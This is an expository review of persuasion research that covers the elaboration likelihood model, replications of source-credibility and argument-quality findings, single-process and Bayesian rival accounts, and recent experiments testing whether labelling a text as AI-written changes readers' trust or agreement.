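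A later and larger meta-analysis, Carpenter (2015), is more favourable. According to Simply Psychology, it pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, that argument quality matters more when people process a message carefully. The general pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but unpublished failures remain a concern, and the finding is about arguments rather than sources.

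### Credibility matters most to people without an opinion

Johnson and Eagly averaged over differences between sources because too few of their studies had varied any one characteristic. In 2010, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel pooled experiments that compared a credible source with a non-credible one (*Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*). They included only studies that had measured attitudes at least twice after the message, to see how long the source's influence lasted. After removing one extreme result, they had 53 sets of results from 4,502 people.

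The credible source had an advantage of 0.35 immediately after the message and 0.21 at the later measurement, on average about two weeks afterwards. In the Yale experiment of 1951, one of the studies included, the advantage fell unusually steeply for the article on atomic submarines, from 0.83 on the day to 0.17 four weeks later.

Kumkale and colleagues expected a source to have the most influence on people who had neither an existing opinion on the topic nor much knowledge from which to form one. Someone who already has an opinion about capital punishment, for example, can rely on that opinion instead of considering who wrote the article. Readers have no existing opinion of a fictitious product, but they may know enough about similar products to form one.

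| Readers | Credible source's advantage at first | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion yet, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people without an opinion, those who knew less relied on the source significantly more. Among people who already had an opinion, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 could have been due to chance. For people without an opinion, a credible source also had a smaller advantage when they saw the message more than once (0.53) than when they saw it once (0.78), although this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. For people with an existing opinion who saw the message once, the advantage was much smaller, at 0.27.

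These findings bear on an argument from 1993. Hamilton, Hunter and Boster had proposed that the peripheral route works only when people are forming an attitude, not when they are changing one. Petty and colleagues answered that a source's influence should not depend on whether people already have an opinion, and cited an experiment in which a credible source had swayed people who did. Kumkale and colleagues replied that the disagreement was about whether a source influences people with opinions more when they are less able or motivated to think, since everyone agreed that it can influence them. The pooled results gave little sign that it influences them more under those conditions. Kumkale and colleagues concluded that forming and changing an attitude differ in degree.

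The source's advantage also faded fastest where it had been largest. It fell by 0.39 among people with neither an opinion nor much knowledge, and by 0.51 among people without an opinion who had seen the message once. Kumkale and colleagues checked whether persuasion by arguments alone faded this quickly, and found that it lasted. In 16 groups that had read a message with no source, attitudes moved back by only 0.07, which chance could explain.

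Petty and Cacioppo's seventh postulate predicts that an expert source's influence will fade faster if readers relied on the source's expertise without examining it. But the influence could also fade because people stop connecting the message with its source, as the Yale researchers suggested. This could happen even if readers had at first considered carefully how much the expert's knowledge was worth. Rapid fading is therefore consistent with an unexamined cue but does not prove that readers failed to examine it.

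The analysis has other limits. Kumkale and colleagues usually had to judge from the topic whether people were likely to have an opinion, because nobody had asked them. Studies about new topics may also have differed from studies about familiar ones in unrecorded ways. Some of the sources differed in expertise, some in honesty and some in both, and the analysis does not separate them. Hardly any of the studies had varied the quality of the arguments, so the results show when people agree with a credible source but not whether they check what it says.

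The results on existing opinions are consistent with the exam experiment, but they also suggest limits on how far its finding applies. Most students had probably never thought about comprehensive exams, so the Princeton professor's name had a good chance of influencing them. The name would probably have had less effect on a subject they had argued about for years, even if they had no stake in the outcome and little inclination to read.

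### Need for cognition and three rounds of testing

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that whether arguments were strong or weak mattered more to people high in need for cognition than to people low in it. Few findings about the elaboration likelihood model have been tested as thoroughly.

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) retested this finding and nine other known ones. They mainly wanted to learn whether students who take part late in the semester give worse data than those who take part early. The students came from 20 university participant pools. According to the abstract, 2,696 students took part, along with 737 people online.

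FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* gives the result for the 2,365 people who did this part of the study in a laboratory. They found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones (F = 79.9, equivalent to a d of about 0.37), a result that would be extremely unlikely if there were no real difference. But the interaction with need for cognition was not reliably different from zero, so there was no good evidence that people who enjoy thinking responded more to the quality of the arguments. FORRT records the outcome as mixed.

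Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the procedure had several possible shortcomings. Under their theory, differences in need for cognition should appear only when the situation leaves people free to think more or less. Even people who most enjoy thinking can do little with a message that is too short or confusing to reward effort, and if the topic seems so important that everyone reads closely, the others will think just as much as they do.

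This kind of defence is easy to offer for any failed replication, so it needs testing. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested it by running the experiment with both the *Many Labs 3* procedure and a revised one that they considered optimal. They found the original interaction only with the revised procedure.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. With the revised procedure, they too found that argument quality mattered more to people high in need for cognition, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one. If the two worked equally well, a difference at least as large as theirs would still appear about one time in seven (p = .135). Luttrell and colleagues' estimates of the need-for-cognition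 effect and of the revised procedure's advantage both fell outside the larger study's range of plausible values.

Ebersole and colleagues expressed the size of the interaction as f², which compares the variation in attitudes that an effect explains with the variation left unexplained. They estimated it at 0.025, with a plausible range from 0.006 to 0.056. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a study needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect:

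number of people ≈ 7.85 ÷ f²

This comes to about 310 people with an f² of 0.025 and about 1,300 with an f² of 0.006. Experiments with 100 or 150 people would usually miss an effect this small, and those that detected it would tend to exaggerate it, because only an overestimate would pass the threshold.

By the same calculation, *Many Labs 3*, with 2,365 people, would almost certainly have detected an f² of 0.025 and had about a 96 percent chance of detecting one of 0.006. The effect was therefore probably very small or absent under the old procedure. The revised procedure may be better, but the study in nine places may have been too small to show it, since detecting a difference between two small effects takes many more people than detecting one of them. The participants may also have differed between the two studies. Ebersole and colleagues recommended using the revised procedure with large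 samples.

Studies of honest sources and of surprising ones both found that the source changed scrutiny mainly among people low in need for cognition. Showing this requires a three-way interaction between the source, the arguments and need for cognition, which is harder to detect than the two-way interaction that proved so small in the results above. The Ohio experiment on unexpected positions tested for it with only 288 people. Sources may affect some readers' scrutiny more than others', but the size of this difference is very uncertain.

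### The razor advertisement in three countries

The 1983 razor experiment, in which either athletes or Bakersfield residents endorsed the product, is one of the most cited studies in advertising research, but other researchers had trouble repeating it early on. According to Kerr, Schultz and colleagues in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, Cole and others followed the original closely in 1990, with slightly different products, and found little or no support for the theory.

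In 2015, Kerr and colleagues published their own attempt, with 218 students in Australia, 315 in Britain and 140 in the United States. They kept the design, the fictitious Edge razor and the choice of a free gift, but replaced the athletes with sports stars whom students in each country might know. They also rewrote the advertisement, because they thought claims such as the razor floating in water would no longer seem relevant. The new claims came from the websites of three razor manufacturers, and a panel of experts matched them to the old ones as closely as possible.

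Kerr and colleagues reproduced the original result in 3 of 27 comparisons. They concluded that people who grew up with digital media probably think about advertising differently. The table shows why the results cannot support that conclusion. For each country, it gives the checks on whether the experiment created the conditions it needed, and the last row gives the difference in attitudes between people who saw strong arguments and people who saw weak ones.

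| Check or result | Original, 1983 | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involved students who recalled that they would choose a razor | 93% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Other students who recalled their alternative gift | 78% | 70% | 79% | 63% |
| Recognised the endorsers | 94% | 74% | 36% | 36% |
| Liked the celebrities more than the ordinary people | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rated strong arguments as more persuasive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
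| Argument-quality gap | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.11 |

To test whether involvement makes arguments matter more, an experiment needs some participants who feel involved and arguments that differ in quality. In Australia, half of the students who were meant to feel involved did not remember that they would be choosing a razor, and students found the strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones. In the United States, the strong arguments were also no more persuasive than the weak ones. Celebrities also cannot serve as a peripheral cue for people who don't recognise them or who like them no better than anyone else.

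The successes that Kerr and colleagues describe all come from Britain, the only country where students noticed the difference between the arguments. Strong arguments significantly improved attitudes among uninvolved British students but not among involved ones, which Kerr and colleagues called the opposite of the original finding. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = .11). British students also liked the razor better when ordinary people endorsed it, rating it 0.88, compared with 0.33 when celebrities did. Because they liked the celebrities no more than the ordinary people, this is not evidence for or against the idea that a well-liked endorser persuades uninvolved readers.

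The count of 27 somewhat overstates the problem. In 1983, the athletes' overall advantage over the Bakersfield residents was not significant at the usual threshold either (p = .09), so a new sample that shows no significant advantage hardly contradicts the original result. The theory also predicts that the endorser's influence depends on involvement, and makes no firm prediction about the overall advantage.

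Kerr and colleagues knew that their manipulations were weaker than the original ones, but replied that some had worked well, so this could not explain everything. That is fair, but testing an interaction requires all of its parts to work in the same people. The prediction still cannot be tested in a country where the involvement manipulation passed its check but there was no difference between the arguments.

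Their results are more troubling as evidence about ordinary advertising. The strong and weak claims were based on the websites of real manufacturers, and most students could hardly tell them apart. If the argument-quality gap appears only when the weak advertisement uses claims like "the razor floats", the theory may accurately describe how people respond to bad arguments but explain little about why they prefer one real brand to another. There is less reason to blame digital media, since Cole and others had similar trouble in 1990, when few people had used the internet.

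### Experts who sound unsure

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) tested whether the effect of a surprising source also occurs when the surprise is how certain the source sounds. People expect experts to sound more certain than non-experts, so they may take more interest in an expert who expresses doubt or a non-expert who sounds certain. In three experiments, non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, and experts were more persuasive when they did not.

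Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated the second experiment from the 2010 paper *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, in which people read a restaurant recommendation. Their replication had 1,018 participants and was published as a Registered Report. The journal reviewed and accepted the plan before anyone collected data, so publication did not depend on the result. FORRT's entry on the 2010 paper records the replication as a failure.

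Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28, whereas Karmarkar and Tormala had found that it made them less persuasive. It helped non-experts by 0.10, which chance could explain. The interaction between expertise and certainty was essentially zero. Løhre and colleagues also tested whether it mattered what reason the source gave for being sure or unsure, and whether the reader disliked uncertainty. Neither made the predicted difference. The results fitted the simpler rule that people find confident sources more convincing, expert or not.

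This result clearly counts against the advice that experts should express doubt in order to persuade, but it is weaker evidence against the broader idea that surprising sources attract scrutiny. A restaurant recommendation can become less persuasive because people read it more closely and find little in it, or because they take doubt as a sign that the restaurant is not very good. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare strong and weak recommendations. The experiments on likable or honest experts and on writers who argue against their group made that comparison, and this result does not bear directly on either. But those experiments are small and rest on similar reasoning, so the result is a reason to repeat them.

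### The untested combination of expertise and involvement

Two of the findings rest on large samples or many studies. People find strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, and they agree more with a credible source than with one that isn't, at least for a while and especially on subjects that are new to them. Neither finding is surprising, and a theory with only one kind of processing could explain both. The elaboration likelihood model's distinctive claim is that the relative influence of arguments and sources depends on how much people think. The evidence for this is much better for arguments than for sources. Even for arguments, the effect of need for cognition is small, and the effect of a personal stake has varied greatly depending on who ran the study.

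None of the large replications tested whether a personal stake reduces an expert's influence. *Many Labs 3* and the two studies that followed it were about arguments and need for cognition. Kerr and colleagues varied the endorsers' fame, not their expertise. Løhre and colleagues varied expertise, but combined it with certainty rather than involvement.

Kumkale and colleagues came closest, because they also sorted their studies by whether the topic affected people's immediate goals. Among people with existing opinions, a credible source had an advantage of 0.33 when the topic did affect them and 0.31 when it did not. This contradicts the sixth postulate, which predicts that the source will matter less to people with something at stake. Among people without an opinion, who are more like the students in the exam experiment, the figures were 0.73 and 0.62. But the 0.73 comes from only two sets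 of results, with forty people in each, so it could easily be far off. The comparison was also between separate studies, whose sources and topics varied.

The best direct evidence is therefore still the 1981 Missouri experiment, in which the interaction between expertise and involvement was barely statistically significant, with an f² of about 0.029. If that were the true effect size, another experiment with 145 students would have only about an even chance of detecting the interaction, and an 80 percent chance would require about 275 students. But results that are barely significant tend to be overestimates. If the true difference were half as large, an 80 percent chance would require about 1,100 students.

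Even that would show only whether students with a stake in the exam agree less readily with an expert. It would take many more students to test whether their stake also changes an expert's effect on scrutiny, because that is a three-way interaction.

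## Rival accounts that treat expertise as evidence

A large replication of the Missouri experiment could confirm that an expert's name matters less to students with a stake in the exam, but it would not explain why. Petty and Cacioppo treat the name as a cue that students use instead of weighing the arguments, while their critics treat it as one more piece of evidence. To the critics, a student who takes the Princeton professor's word reasons from a fact about the professor, much as a student impressed by the grades at Duke University reasons from a fact about exams.

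### One process instead of two

*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) proposed the unimodel, a theory that people form opinions by reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. In this theory, information counts as evidence for anyone who already believes a rule connecting it with that conclusion.

Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of Dr Smith, an environmental specialist who wants to ban freon from household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, and concludes from Smith's argument that freon should be banned. Another has no such belief but thinks experts are generally right, and reaches the same conclusion because Smith is an expert. The elaboration likelihood model would usually put the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral one. In Kruglanski and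 Thompson's view, both listeners use the same if-then reasoning but start from different premises.

They compare arguments and cues to tablets and caplets of the painkiller Tylenol. A caplet may contain more of the drug than a tablet, but at equal doses the shape makes no difference. In their view, arguments and cues likewise persuade equally when they match on factors such as how relevant the information seems, how hard it is to take in and when it appears. Relevance depends on what a person already believes. A devout reader may trust a religious text over a flawless secular argument, while someone who distrusts institutions may prefer a poor argument to the word of a famous expert.

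Kruglanski and Thompson had to explain why so many experiments had found that involvement affects cues and arguments differently. They examined thirteen influential studies and judged that in every one the cue was easier to process than the arguments. In most of them the cue was also much shorter and came before the arguments. The Missouri students, for example, read a short statement about the source before they heard eight developed arguments. Students with no stake in the exam may have relied on the source because that information was easy to process, and having a stake may have made the arguments more influential because their length demanded more effort. If so, the researchers attributed to the type of information an effect that came from how difficult it was to process.

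Length cannot be the whole explanation, because in two of the thirteen studies the source information was about as long as the arguments. One of these, Chaiken's experiment with the likable administrator, gave weak evidence of a similar trade-off.

Kruglanski (2020) later described the theory in more general terms, listing two properties of the information (its relevance to the person and the apparent difficulty of the judgement) and three of the person (motivation to think, mental capacity and any wish to reach a particular answer). On this account, people should recognise the relevance of information more easily when they have more motivation and capacity to think about it. Kruglanski's research group at the University of Maryland applies the same criticism in *The Unimodel* to other theories that divide judgement into two kinds.

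### A one-page résumé instead of a name

If difficulty is what matters, a long and demanding description of an expert should, like a long argument, influence mainly people who are willing and able to study it. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this prediction in three experiments at the University of Maryland, again with the comprehensive exam as the topic.

Students read a one-page résumé of David Whittaker, who had a bachelor's degree in communications. In the expert version he had published and lectured on the university curriculum, while in the other he had worked on physical education for primary-school children with special needs. Everyone then read the same letter from Whittaker in favour of the exam, with four fairly weak arguments and two strong ones.

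One experiment varied involvement by telling students that the exam would come either to universities including their own or only to universities in the Midwest. In another, all students expected the exam at their own university, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. Petty, Wells and Brock had found in 1976 that distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, and Kruglanski and Thompson wanted to know whether it would also reduce the effect of a long résumé. A further experiment repeated the distraction task and added a two-sentence description of Whittaker for comparison. The table shows how much more students favoured the exam, on a scale from −4 to +4, when Whittaker was an expert.

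| Description of Whittaker | Involved and undistracted students | Uninvolved or distracted students |
|---|---|---|
| One page, involvement varied | 1.17 | −0.53 |
| One page, distraction varied | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| One page, distraction varied again | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Two sentences, distraction varied | 1.09 | 1.86 |

With the one-page résumé, Whittaker's expertise helped him only among students who had a reason to read carefully and could pay attention. This is the reverse of the Missouri pattern. When the description was two sentences long, distraction did not reduce the advantage of expertise. The effect of distraction depended significantly on the length of the description (F = 6.10), in a sample of about 126 students split into eight groups.

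The negative numbers are harder to explain. If distracted students could not work out from the résumé whether Whittaker was an expert, his expertise should have made no difference to them. But they leaned towards the non-expert in both experiments that gave them a number to remember, and in the later one the difference was roughly at the usual threshold for significance. Uninvolved students leaned the same way. Part of each interaction therefore comes from a reversal that neither theory predicts.

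These three experiments also used the same letter, with no strong and weak versions to compare. They show when students use information about a source, but not whether that information changed how closely the students checked the arguments.

Kruglanski and Thompson left the source out of a final experiment, with 174 students. The students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and the quality of each set varied separately. Among students who would not be affected, strong short arguments beat weak ones by 1.27 points, while the quality of the long arguments made a difference of only 0.08. Among students who would be affected, the differences were 0.20 for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The short arguments mattered mainly to students who would not be affected, as the professor's name had in Missouri, although they were arguments about the exam. The result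 for the short arguments only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (F = 3.99), as the result for the professor's name had.

### Replies from the two-route side

One objection to the résumé experiments is that an expert source can bias careful thinking. Whittaker's letter mixed strong and weak arguments, so involved students might have judged them more favorably because they came from an expert, as careful readers in the answering-machine experiment did when the source was a trusted magazine.

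Kruglanski and Thompson checked this against the thoughts that students listed afterwards. General thoughts about the exam, together with students' own new arguments, accounted for the combined effect of expertise and involvement or distraction, but thoughts about the letter's arguments did not. One student's new argument was that professors would start to "teach to the test". Kruglanski and Thompson concluded that a long résumé can prompt people to think about an issue without biasing how they read the message.

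This answer depends on a narrow definition of the central route. Petty and Cacioppo define elaboration as relating a message to what one already knows, so a student who thinks of another reason to support the exam is elaborating. By that definition, the expert's résumé biased careful thinking, which the elaboration likelihood model allows. The experiment without a source is harder to dismiss, because it included no expert who could have biased participants' thinking.

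Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer replied in the same issue of the journal that the elaboration likelihood model had never equated cues with sources or arguments with messages. They said it distinguishes between the ways people use information. This is a fair account of the 1986 theory, but it makes the résumé results less informative. If a résumé counts as an argument whenever careful readers use it, no experiment of this kind could count against the model.

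In 1994 Petty had also suggested several reasons why careful readers might be less influenced by a name. They may pay it less attention, or the arguments may push it out of mind or outweigh it. They may think about it too little to form a strong view, or consider it and decide that it is not very relevant. Kruglanski and Thompson accept all of these reasons but point out that each could apply equally to a short argument followed by long ones.

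In *Persuasion* (2008), Petty and Briñol used the history of persuasion research to argue for several processes. Theories in which each factor worked in only one way could not accommodate the contradictory results of earlier research, so theories with several processes replaced them. But Kruglanski and Thompson also expect the effect of expertise to vary with motivation and ability, so their theory can accommodate most of the results that the earlier ones could not.

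The two sides do disagree about why some attitudes last. Petty and Cacioppo credit the weighing of arguments. In the single-process account, how long an attitude lasts depends on how thoroughly people thought, whatever they thought about. Someone who has worked through an expert's long record should therefore keep the resulting opinion as long as someone who has worked through a long argument. Testing this would require measuring attitudes again some weeks later, and the Maryland experiments measured them only once.

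### Inferring expertise from the arguments

In the Missouri experiment, Petty and colleagues told students to rate the author's qualifications regardless of how they felt about his message, but argument quality still affected the ratings far more (F = 39.20) than the description of the source did (F = 4.86). Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, argued that students with a stake in the exam may therefore have relied on expertise after all. They could have ignored the description, judged the author's expertise from his arguments, and then applied the rule that experts can be trusted.

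In that case, a strong argument can persuade either by supporting the conclusion directly or by making its author seem knowledgeable about the subject. Both would produce a large argument-quality gap, so researchers cannot use the gap to distinguish them.

Reimer and colleagues looked for the indirect path among 97 psychology students at the University of Basel. The students read an invented university magazine article that proposed halving the compulsory credits in biological psychology and giving students more optional courses. The author was either a psychology student about to finish a master's degree or a younger chemistry student. The strong arguments included better job prospects from studying other subjects. One of the weak arguments was that a student had found last term's anatomy lecture boring.

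Again, the arguments affected the author's perceived expertise (F = 24.76) more than the description did (F = 4.53). On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the proposal 1.86 after strong arguments and 0.24 after weak ones. The description had no reliable effect on their attitude. This matches the Missouri results for students with a stake.

To estimate the indirect path, Reimer and colleagues measured how strongly students' ratings of the arguments predicted their attitudes, before and after controlling for perceived expertise. The coefficient fell from 0.60 to 0.54, so perceived expertise accounted for about a tenth of the relationship. The indirect path was significant only in a one-tailed test (z = 1.76).

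The analysis is also correlational, as Reimer and colleagues acknowledge. Students who liked the proposal may have decided afterwards that its author was well informed. The researchers had expected the indirect path to be stronger among students who felt they knew little about the credit system, but the evidence for this was mixed. Students who thought they knew the system well did no better on a test of it than the others, but were less willing to answer "I do not know".

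The Basel study leaves the reinterpretation possible but gives it little support, because most of the effect of good arguments seems not to have depended on what readers thought of the author. A more direct test would let people read a strong message, then tell some of them that its author knew nothing about the subject and had copied it. If they had been relying on inferred expertise, their agreement should fall. Even if the reinterpretation were correct, it would not mean that the students were less careful, because they would still have had to judge the arguments before drawing conclusions about the author.

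### Combining the source and the argument with Bayes' rule

Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner argued in 2009 that people should use the reliability of a source to decide how much weight its arguments deserve. They drew on Bayes' rule, which Hahn also uses to define argument strength. An argument usually contains claims a reader cannot check, such as the rise in grades at Duke University, and those claims are worth little if the author might have invented them.

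As an example with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that exams raise achievement and that they do not. A reliable source would offer a certain strong argument with a probability of 0.8 if exams raise achievement and 0.2 if they don't. For a weak argument, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. An unreliable source would offer either argument with a probability of 0.5 whether or not exams raise achievement, so its arguments are not evidence either way.

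The reader does not know for certain which kind of source this is, and has to average the two possibilities. If the chance that the source is reliable is 0.9, the calculation for the strong argument is:

probability of the argument if exams work = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

probability of the argument if they do not = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23

The reader started at even odds, so the new probability that exams work is 0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.23), or 0.77. The table gives the results for all four combinations.

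| Chance that the source is reliable | After the strong argument | After the weak argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

In this calculation, the gap is three times as large for the credible source, although the reader considers every argument equally carefully whoever wrote it. If an expert's name made people stop checking, the gap should be smaller for the expert.

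A larger effect of argument quality when the source is an expert is therefore weaker evidence of closer reading than it first appears. Field-dependent people responded more to the quality of a professor's arguments than to that of a high-school student's, but they may have read both reports in the same way and discounted the student's facts. The same could be true of the Houston students and the good explainer. Reading times would help separate the two explanations, since discounting a claim requires no extra reading.

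The prediction also depends on how expertise enters the calculation. Some arguments, such as those from logic or arithmetic, can be checked without trusting anyone, so an expert's endorsement is separate evidence. Suppose the strong argument multiplies the odds by 4 and the weak one by 1.5, whoever offers it, and an expert's endorsement multiplies them by a further 9. Starting from even odds, the reader reaches a probability of 0.97 after the expert's strong argument and 0.93 after the weak one, compared with 0.80 and 0.60 when the source's endorsement has no evidential value. Here the expert narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.04, again without any change in how carefully the reader reads, because argument strength makes little difference to someone who is already nearly certain.

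Bayesian models can therefore imitate both raised and lowered scrutiny, so researchers have to decide in advance whether readers could check the arguments for themselves. In 2015 Harris and colleagues separated expertise from trustworthiness in their model. In the simplest version, a source is informative only if it is both knowledgeable and honest. If the two are independent, a source with a 0.9 chance of each has a 0.81 chance of being informative. If the chance of honesty is only 0.3, this falls to 0.27. The flexibility of these models is therefore limited: when arguments depend on the source for their facts, argument quality should matter most if the source is an honest expert.

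By contrast, Ziegler and colleagues detected no effect of argument quality when the source was an honest expert. Treating the endorsement as separate evidence would explain that result, but it would also predict a large effect of argument quality for a dishonest non-expert, and they detected none. Neither simple calculation fits both results, but an account based on surprise does. If everyone weighs all the evidence, it is also hard to explain the experiments in which honest sources reduced scrutiny among people who dislike mental effort.

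Bayes' rule can also describe the inference that Reimer and colleagues proposed. Suppose that 70 percent of experts' reports contain strong arguments, compared with 30 percent of non-experts' reports. A reader who initially thinks an author is equally likely to be an expert or a non-expert should put the probability of expertise at 70 percent after reading strong arguments and 30 percent after reading weak ones. On this account, it is sensible to infer an author's expertise from the quality of the arguments, as well as to consider the author's expertise when judging them.

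### A direct comparison of the two models

Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the two models against each other with 260 people recruited online. Participants read four short dialogues in which a man recommends headphones, hiking shoes, a stock or a bet on a horse race to a woman. The strong arguments cited data, and the weak ones cited personal opinions.

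The reliable man meant well and spoke from extensive knowledge, while the unreliable one intended to deceive and passed on the view of someone whose job had little to do with the subject. For half of the participants, the woman always had experience in the area and a good reason to care about the decision, and for the other half she had neither. Participants then estimated how likely she was to follow the recommendation.

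Madsen and Wong measured the change from an assumed starting probability of 0.5. Reliable sources raised the probability by an average of 0.26, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.17. Strong arguments raised it by 0.11, while weak ones lowered it by 0.01. Both the source and the arguments mattered whether or not the woman was motivated and knowledgeable. The full statistical model explained 56 percent of the variation in answers, and 55 percent without information about her motivation and knowledge.

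For the motivated woman, the gap between strong and weak arguments was 0.19 with a reliable source and 0.08 with an unreliable one, the same pattern as in the worked example. For the unmotivated woman, the gap showed no sign of depending on the source (p = .95), although the Bayesian model predicts that it should. Madsen and Wong suggest that combining the two kinds of information takes effort, which brings something like the elaboration continuum back into a Bayesian account.

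The experiment's main weakness is that participants judged a fictional character instead of being persuaded themselves. The description of the woman changed only her motivation, not that of the participants. Someone paid to read about an uninterested shopper may study the dialogue closely and conclude that a good argument would influence her, even if a real uninterested shopper would not have listened. The experiment therefore tests people's beliefs about persuasion and cannot show that low motivation leaves real readers equally responsive to arguments.

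Madsen and Wong also tested a strict version of the elaboration likelihood model, in which arguments matter only at high elaboration and sources only at low elaboration. Petty and Cacioppo's own version allows both to have some influence at every level of elaboration. The large effect of the source is hard to interpret too, because two statements described the man's reliability and only one gave the argument. His knowledge also came up in the last line of the dialogue, where participants were most likely to remember it.

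The Bayesian predictions correlated strongly with participants' answers (0.85), but much of the variation came from the difference between reliable and unreliable men, and any theory in which people distrust a deceiver would predict that difference. Belief fell after an unreliable recommendation, which supports one feature of Bayesian models. In these models, a recommendation from an uninformed source should leave belief unchanged, but a recommendation from a source that is more likely to recommend a product when it is bad than when it is good gives people a reason to believe the product is bad.

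### When it is reasonable to defer to an expert

If expertise is evidence, accepting an expert's conclusion unchecked can be a good decision. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that an expert has the evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way, as in Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. A person who refused to rely on anyone else would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

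A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten, and a reader who studies the arguments is right 65 percent of the time. Suppose also that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that the expert and the reader make mistakes independently. If they agree, the chance that they are right is about 94 percent. If they disagree, the expert is still right about 83 percent of the time. Checking should therefore change the reader's confidence but not the reader's answer, unless the reader's own judgement is more accurate than the expert's, as it might be on a narrow point such as an error in arithmetic.

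It is hard to know that an expert is right nine times in ten. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered a related problem, how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and past performance.

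Each has its problems. A novice may not understand the arguments, but may still be able to notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them. Agreement among ten experts is little better as evidence than one expert's opinion if the other nine would have repeated whatever the first one said. An endorsement that would have come whether or not the claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Goldman thought that past performance was often the best guide, because a novice can sometimes check a result without understanding how the expert reached it, as when someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse sees whether it happens.

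Psychologists' categories do not match these tests. The Princeton professor and the famous athletes both worked as cues for uninvolved people, but a professor of education probably knows something about exams, whereas a golfer's fame is almost no evidence of a razor's quality. The peripheral route therefore includes both sensible deference and mistakes. The single-process account does not separate them either, because it explains which rules people follow but not whether those rules are true.

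Deferring to experts can also be reasonable for each reader but cause problems if everyone does it. An expert's record is informative only because somebody compared earlier claims with the facts. If all readers accept a professor's reports because earlier ones were sound, they cannot tell when the quality drops.

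## Experiments that label the same text as human or AI

Goldman's tests for choosing an expert, such as credentials and past performance, are hard to apply to a text by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It has no degree or profession, and readers may disagree about whether it counts as an expert. To study what readers assume, researchers have used much the same design as Hovland and Weiss did at Yale in 1951. They give people the same text and vary only the source label, a statement of who or what wrote it.

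People in these experiments read the same text, randomly labeled as human or AI, so researchers can attribute a reliable difference in responses to the label. Most researchers have measured only whether people trust the text or agree with it. Few have varied argument quality, so few can tell whether an AI label changes how closely people read.

### Trust and agreement

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested an AI label on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half saw a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small icon. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about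 the policy, but it had no detectable effect on their support for the policy.

The label had less effect on perceived accuracy among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. The label came at the end, so many people had probably read the article before they saw it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how an AI label affects reading.

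Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured 1,601 Americans' opinions before and after they read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the argument, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and others saw no label. On average, the arguments moved support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

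The AI label reduced this effect by 1.04 points compared with the human label, but chance could easily explain the difference. The plausible range runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the AI label might still reduce a message's effect by almost a third. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by only 0.11 points. The labels also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

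By subtraction, the human expert's label added only about one point compared with no label, so the experiment does not show that readers regard AI as equal to a human expert. A human expert should have had a good chance of making a difference, because the topics were little discussed and Kumkale and colleagues had found that credible sources matter most to people without an opinion. People may have responded to the arguments rather than the labels. Gallegos and colleagues describe the arguments as logical and based on evidence, but there was no weak version to test this. Both labels also included the word "expert", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of claimed expertise.

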